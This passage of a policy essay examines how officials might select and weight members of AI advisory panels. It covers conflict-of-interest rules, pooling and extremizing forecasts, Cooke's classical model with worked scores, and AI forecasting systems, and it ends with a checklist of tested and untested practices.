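The UN was less strict about companies. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allowed at most two people from any one employer and barred UN staff, but not company staff. Candidates had to disclose every conflict of interest, and members must keep doing so throughout their three-year terms. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

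The *International AI Safety Report* gives its chair and a team of more than 30 writers full discretion over the text, while an advisory panel nominated by governments provides only technical feedback. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the reviewers, but none of the writers lists a frontier company as an employer.

| Body or law | Selects for | Excludes or limits | Term | Tests accuracy? |
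|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAST | Distinction, diverse expertise | Federal staff, apart from certain officials | Council lapses after two years unless extended | No |
| US Federal Advisory Committee Act | Balance of viewpoints | No category of people | Two years, renewable | No |
| National Academies | Expertise, balance | People with relevant conflicts, unless unavoidable and disclosed | One study | No |
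| EU scientific panel | Up-to-date expertise, spread of nationalities | Employees and some contractors of AI providers | Two years, renewable | No |
| UN panel | Outstanding expertise, balance of region, discipline and sex | UN staff, and more than two people from one country or employer | Three years | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Chair's team, plus government nominees as reviewers | Companies may review but did not write | One edition | No, but it cites scored forecasters |

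None of the six assesses whether a candidate's past forecasts were right. The safety report comes closest, because its 2026 edition used forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

The bodies also overlap. At least ten of the 60 members of the EU panel wrote, advised on or reviewed the 2026 safety report, and Yoshua Bengio sits on the EU panel, co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the safety report. These people are well qualified, and nobody broke a rule. But an official who hears the same view from all three bodies has heard something closer to one opinion than to three, because if one body is wrong, the others probably are too.

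### Exclude company staff or make them declare

The case for exclusion is mostly about trust. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), by five researchers at a Swedish university, criticised the UN panel for naming its donors without publishing the amounts or any declarations by individual members. It stressed that this was not evidence of capture, but called for itemised declarations and a standing committee that could tell members to step aside. Among other bodies, the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable public database of members' declarations, while the UN's climate panel has a committee review them in confidence.

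A panel that excludes insiders loses their knowledge, and the EU reduces this loss with a power that the other five lack. A panel member assigned to a task can ask the AI Office to demand information from a developer if a third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members, supports the request. The Office can refuse, and only the members working on the task see the developer's answer. If the power works, the panel will learn some of what an insider would have known without giving an insider a vote.

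Nobody has compared a panel that includes company staff with one that excludes them, on the same questions. An official can still limit how far one interested member moves the result by using the median forecast instead of the mean. Suppose ten members put the chance of some capability by next year at 10, 15, 20, 20, 25, 30, 30, 35, 40 and 45%. The mean is 27% and the median is 27.5%. An executive whose company would gain from a high number then joins and says 95%. The mean rises to 33%, but the median rises only to 30%. The median would also have been 30% if the executive had said 50%, so the exaggeration didn't affect it. Requiring members to declare their interests and using the median therefore provides much of the protection that exclusion would, provided that interested members are a small minority, which they are not on PCAST.

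### Why pooling works, and when it doesn't

Pooling needs no change in membership. The chair asks every member for a private probability and combines the answers. The gain comes from an identity that holds for any set of probabilities $p_i$ with mean $\bar p$ and any outcome $o$:

$$(\bar p - o)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - o)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2$$

The left side is the Brier penalty of the average forecast. The right side is the members' average penalty minus the variance of their answers. If five members of a committee say 40%, five say 80%, and the event happens, their penalties are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. The variance is 0.04, so the pooled forecast of 60% has a penalty of 0.16. If the event doesn't happen, the members' average penalty is 0.40 and the pooled forecast's is 0.36. Either way, the pooled forecast's penalty is lower than the members' average by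 exactly the variance of their answers.

Pooling forecasts doesn't help if all ten members of a panel say 40%. An official who wants pooling to help should appoint members who are likely to make different mistakes, and this is a better argument for mixing disciplines than fairness is. Balancing the panel by nationality may not produce different mistakes, since researchers in Paris and Toronto read many of the same papers.

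In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's, but not more accurate than a trend line drawn through past data. A chair should therefore show members that trend line before they forecast and ask anyone who departs from it to explain why.

There is a further refinement. If members hold different pieces of evidence, each will be too cautious, because none has seen what the others have, and the average will be too cautious as well. Researchers on the US intelligence tournament corrected for this by pushing the average away from 50%:

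$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

With $a = 2$, an average of 70% becomes 84%. This adjustment improved the pooled forecasts of people who had worked separately, but it helped less with teams, whose members had already shared what they knew. A committee that has met nine times is more like a team, so a chair should not adjust its median unless its medians on past questions were too close to 50%.

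Members should also give probabilities as numbers instead of words. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues took hundreds of thousands of forecasts from the same tournament and rounded them to the seven bands of the US intelligence scale. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. This is direct evidence that a panel loses information from its better members when it writes "likely" instead of a number.

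### Choosing people by their record

Forecasting skill persists, at least on geopolitical questions. Tetlock reported that about 70% of superforecasters were still in the top 2% a year later, whereas luck alone would have kept 2% of them there. By then the organisers had put them in teams together, which probably explains some of that persistence.

If some people are reliably better, a small group of them may beat a large mixed panel. Whether it does depends on how closely people's errors agree. If each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average of $n$ members has variance

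$$V = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If panel members' errors are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of 20 forecasts has an error variance of $0.05\sigma^2$ and the average of five has $0.20\sigma^2$. Five people would therefore need less than a quarter of the usual individual error variance to be more accurate than the 20. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figures are $0.525\sigma^2$ and $0.60\sigma^2$, and the five are more accurate if their individual error variance is more than 12.5% lower. Errors in AI forecasts tend to be correlated, which favours a small group of more accurate forecasters.

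Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found that averaging about five judges with the best recent records did well on both laboratory estimates and economic forecasts. It was also safer than following the judge with the best record, who has often just been lucky. Those records came from the same kind of task, though, and few candidates for an AI panel have a record of scored AI forecasts. Even after 50 scored questions, the worse of two forecasters sometimes has the better score.

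A short test could substitute for a missing forecasting record. The organisers of the intelligence tournament tested volunteers on reasoning, political knowledge and open-mindedness, and people who did well on these tests forecast somewhat better. Once forecasters have answered a reasonable number of questions, their past accuracy predicts their future accuracy better than the tests. The Forecasting Research Institute has been developing a short test to identify promising forecasters.

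Another shortcut is to score people before the outcomes are known, by how close their forecasts are to the crowd's median. This works when the crowd is accurate, but it is a bad way to choose an AI panel because it could penalize the better forecasters. In 2022, superforecasters all but ruled out AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. A candidate who had said 60% would have looked like the worst forecaster in the group for three years, until AI systems reached gold-medal level that month.

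### Credit for what a member adds

An existing panel can weight its members instead of replacing them. David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed weighting each person by their contribution, meaning how much worse the group's score would have been without them.

Suppose three members say 60%, a fourth says 90%, and the event happens. The group's mean is 67.5%, and its penalty is 0.106. Without the fourth member, the mean is 60% and the penalty 0.16, so that member contributed 0.054. Without one of the others, the mean is 70% and the penalty 0.09, so each of them made the group's forecast slightly worse, by 0.016. After many questions, anyone whose average contribution is negative gets no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to their average contributions.

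The method gives more weight to people who are right when the rest are wrong, and a panel of similar people needs such members. It gives less weight to a member who is accurate but only repeats what the others say. Budescu and Chen tried it on 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events. It beat the plain average and weights based on each person's accuracy, and it also did well on economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank.

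Weighting members by their past accuracy requires a set of questions that every member has answered and whose outcomes are known. A committee that disbands after one report will never have such a set, but the EU and UN panels will serve for two or three years and could build one in their first year. Such weighting is also risky in AI because a member who always predicts faster progress would have earned a large weight over the past five years, and would keep it for some time after progress slowed.

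### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for weighting a panel that has no shared track record. Engineers and scientists have used it on problems including nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions. The organisers create a record by testing members with seed questions in their own field. For an AI panel, a seed question might be what the best score on a named benchmark will be at the end of next month.

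For each question, every member gives three values. They think there is a 5% chance that the true answer lies below the lowest, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it lies below the highest. The three values make four bands. If the member's uncertainty is realistic, the true answers should fall into the bands in the proportions

$$p = (0.05,\ 0.45,\ 0.45,\ 0.05)$$

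After $N$ seed questions, the organisers work out the observed shares $s$ and measure how far they are from $p$:

$$I = \sum_{j=1}^{4} s_j \ln\frac{s_j}{p_j}$$

A band with no answers in it adds zero. A larger $I$ means a worse match. For a member with realistic uncertainty, chance alone makes $2NI$ roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such a member would have a gap at least as large as the one observed. A score near 1 means that the gap could easily be luck, and a score near 0 means that it almost certainly isn't.

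With 20 questions, a perfect match would be 1, 9, 9 and 1 answers in the four bands:

| Member | Answers in each band | $2NI$ | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Careful, with one answer moved | 3, 8, 8, 1 | 2.8 | 0.42 |
| Overconfident | 7, 4, 4, 5 | 30.4 | about one in a million |

The careful member's shares are (0.10, 0.40, 0.45, 0.05). The overconfident member's are (0.35, 0.20, 0.20, 0.25). The first and last of these shares add up to 0.60, so 12 of the 20 answers fell outside ranges that should have missed only two.

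A member could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the organisers also score how much the ranges tell them. For each question they set a background range, which runs from the lowest value that anyone gave to the highest, plus a margin of 10% at each end. They then apply the same formula, comparing the member's bands with an even spread over that range. If $r_j$ is the share of the background range that band $j$ covers, the information score is

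$$K = \sum_{j=1}^{4} p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{r_j}$$

On a range from 0 to 100, a member who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04, one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. The organisers average each member's scores over the questions.

A member's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off. If the careful member has a calibration score of 0.83 and an average information score of 0.55, their weight is 0.46. If the overconfident member scores 1.15 for information, their weight is still about one in a million. Calibration scores differ by factors of thousands or more and information scores by much less, so narrow ranges can't make up for being usually wrong.

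Finally the organisers scale the weights to add up to 1 and use them to average the members' probability distributions on the questions that matter. They usually choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions, which can leave a few people with all the weight, though everybody still takes part in the discussion.

### Does Cooke's method work on new questions?

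Weights will naturally look good on the questions that organisers used to set them. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional studies that had used the method since 2006. On the seed questions used to set the weights, the weighted forecasts beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. In a harder test, they set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the forecasts on the other 20%. The weighted forecasts beat equal weights in 26 of the 33. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this strong would happen about once in a thousand times.

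The weighted forecasts won on a score that multiplies calibration by information. On the new questions, they had only about three quarters of the calibration score of the equal-weight forecasts, but about twice the information. Weighting therefore mainly made the ranges narrower and somewhat less reliable. That is a good trade for someone choosing the height of a sea wall, but less attractive to a security agency whose worst mistake would be to rule something out too confidently.

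Robert Clemen raised the main objection in 2008. He left out one seed question at a time, set the weights using the rest and predicted the answer to the missing one. The weighted forecasts beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, and chance alone would produce at least that many wins about 21% of the time. Cooke replied that leaving out one question is biased against his method, because dropping a question that a member got badly wrong raises that member's weight in the forecast for that same question. His point is sound, and it is why the later test held out a fifth of the questions at a time. Even so, much of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and people who work with him.

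In a 2021 study, Cooke, Deniz Marti and Thomas Mazzuchi tested whether differences in performance between panel members were due to luck. They repeatedly shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel and compared the shuffled panels with the real ones. Performance differed far more among real members than chance could explain, so some people are better at this than others, and giving every member equal weight ignores that difference.

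The method has a problem peculiar to AI, because the chi-squared test assumes that seed questions are independent. A member who knows the field well but underestimates its general pace might have 20 answers that fall 0, 3, 8 and 9 in the four bands. This gives a $2NI$ of 31, worse than that of the overconfident member in the table. But if the questions are all about language models and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 20 questions carry about as much information as two independent ones, and the formula counts a single mistake nine times. Organisers can reduce the problem by spreading the questions across areas such as software, robotics, chips, revenue and adoption, and by treating very small scores as weaker evidence of poor calibration than they appear to be.

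Twenty questions also give only a coarse measure. In the table, one answer in a different band halved the careful member's weight. It seems reasonable for an AI panel to use Cooke's method only to drop members with very poor scores, weight the rest equally, and publish the result with and without the dropped members. Nobody has tested this compromise on AI questions.

An eminent scientist may refuse out of pride to take a test, particularly if it could leave them with a weight of zero. Organisers can keep scores private by telling each member only their own. If a candidate still refuses, the official can find another.

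### AI systems as forecasters

By mid-2026 a panel could also consult AI forecasting systems. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores such systems on questions generated automatically from published data, such as economic statistics and share prices, and on questions taken from forecasting platforms. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final number. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions.

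The superforecasters last answered in 2024, so the organisers had to estimate statistically how that group would have done on later questions. The organisers acknowledge that this weakens the comparison, because the estimate gets less reliable with time. They planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim. It objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also cites an earlier ForecastBench finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model had been shown. A panel that can already see market prices gains nothing from a system that copies them.

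Good Judgment's own counter-example is weaker. It cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. In September 2025 superforecasters held at 100% for a cut while the market was in the low 90s, and the cut came. But the Brier penalty for saying 92% is only 0.006, so one such decision hardly distinguishes good forecasters from slightly worse ones. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but it is right that similar benchmark scores don't show that an AI system can judge an unusual event with little data behind it. Many questions about AI policy involve such events.

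An advisory panel should include one or two AI systems as extra forecasters, since they can answer within minutes and again every week. The organisers should withhold market prices from the systems and score them only on questions that were still open when they answered, because their training data may contain the answers to older questions. ForecastBench's automatic questions cover conflict, economics and finance, so good results on them don't show that AI systems forecast AI progress well. If the systems' forecasts reflect the optimism or caution of their training text, they will make the same mistakes as the members.

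AI systems have also made it harder to test candidates' forecasting skill. A candidate who answers seed questions at home can now consult a system that forecasts about as well as a superforecaster, and the test would then measure the system's ability instead of the candidate's. Organisers should either supervise the test in person or allow AI and judge what the candidate adds to its forecasts.

### A checklist for the appointing official

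Some of the most common advice about AI panels, such as choosing members with recent hands-on experience, has never been tested. The argument for hands-on experience is strong, since the experts may have beaten the superforecasters in 2022 only because they had heard the latest results. But hearing about results is different from running models, and no one has compared panels with and without hands-on members. An official can ask candidates which current models they have built or evaluated in the past six months, and what surprised them.

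Short terms are also untested. If task length went on doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow a hundredfold during a two-year term on the EU panel and a thousandfold during a three-year term on the UN panel. Someone the UN chose in 2026 for up-to-date knowledge may have little of it left by 2029 unless they keep working with the models. But if a member leaves after a year, the panel loses the forecasting record it needs to weight that member by performance. A two-year term with a yearly check on hands-on work might meet both needs.

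There is better, though indirect, evidence for setting fixed dates to update forecasts. In the intelligence tournament, people who revised their forecasts often were more accurate, but they may simply have been more diligent. The UN's AI panel already reports every year, while the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The AI panel could update a table of probabilities every three months without revising the rest of its report.

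| What to do | Status | Basis, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Collect private probabilities and publish the median | Tested | Medians beat typical individuals in the 2022 tournament |
| Use numbers instead of words such as "likely" | Tested | Rounding to the intelligence scale reduced accuracy |
| Let members discuss and then answer again in private | Tested | Accuracy improved in Burgman's workshops, which were outside AI |
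| Choose members by past accuracy on similar questions | Tested | Superforecasters and small groups of top performers, mostly outside AI |
| Weight members by contribution | Tested | Current events and economic forecasts, not AI |
| Weight members by Cooke's method | Tested, with mixed results | Narrower ranges but lower calibration on new questions |
| Add an AI system to the pool | Tested against people, not as a panel member | Comparison relies on superforecasters' answers from 2024 |
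| Require recent hands-on work with current models | Only argued for | No comparison of panels with and without it |
| Declare interests instead of excluding company staff | Only argued for | No comparison of accuracy; a median limits one member's influence |
| Publish each member's probabilities, with or without names | Only argued for | Makes scoring possible, but named members may become more cautious |
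| Keep terms short | Only argued for | Conflicts with building up a record for each member |
| Set dates for updating forecasts | Only argued for | Frequent updaters were more accurate, perhaps because they were more diligent |
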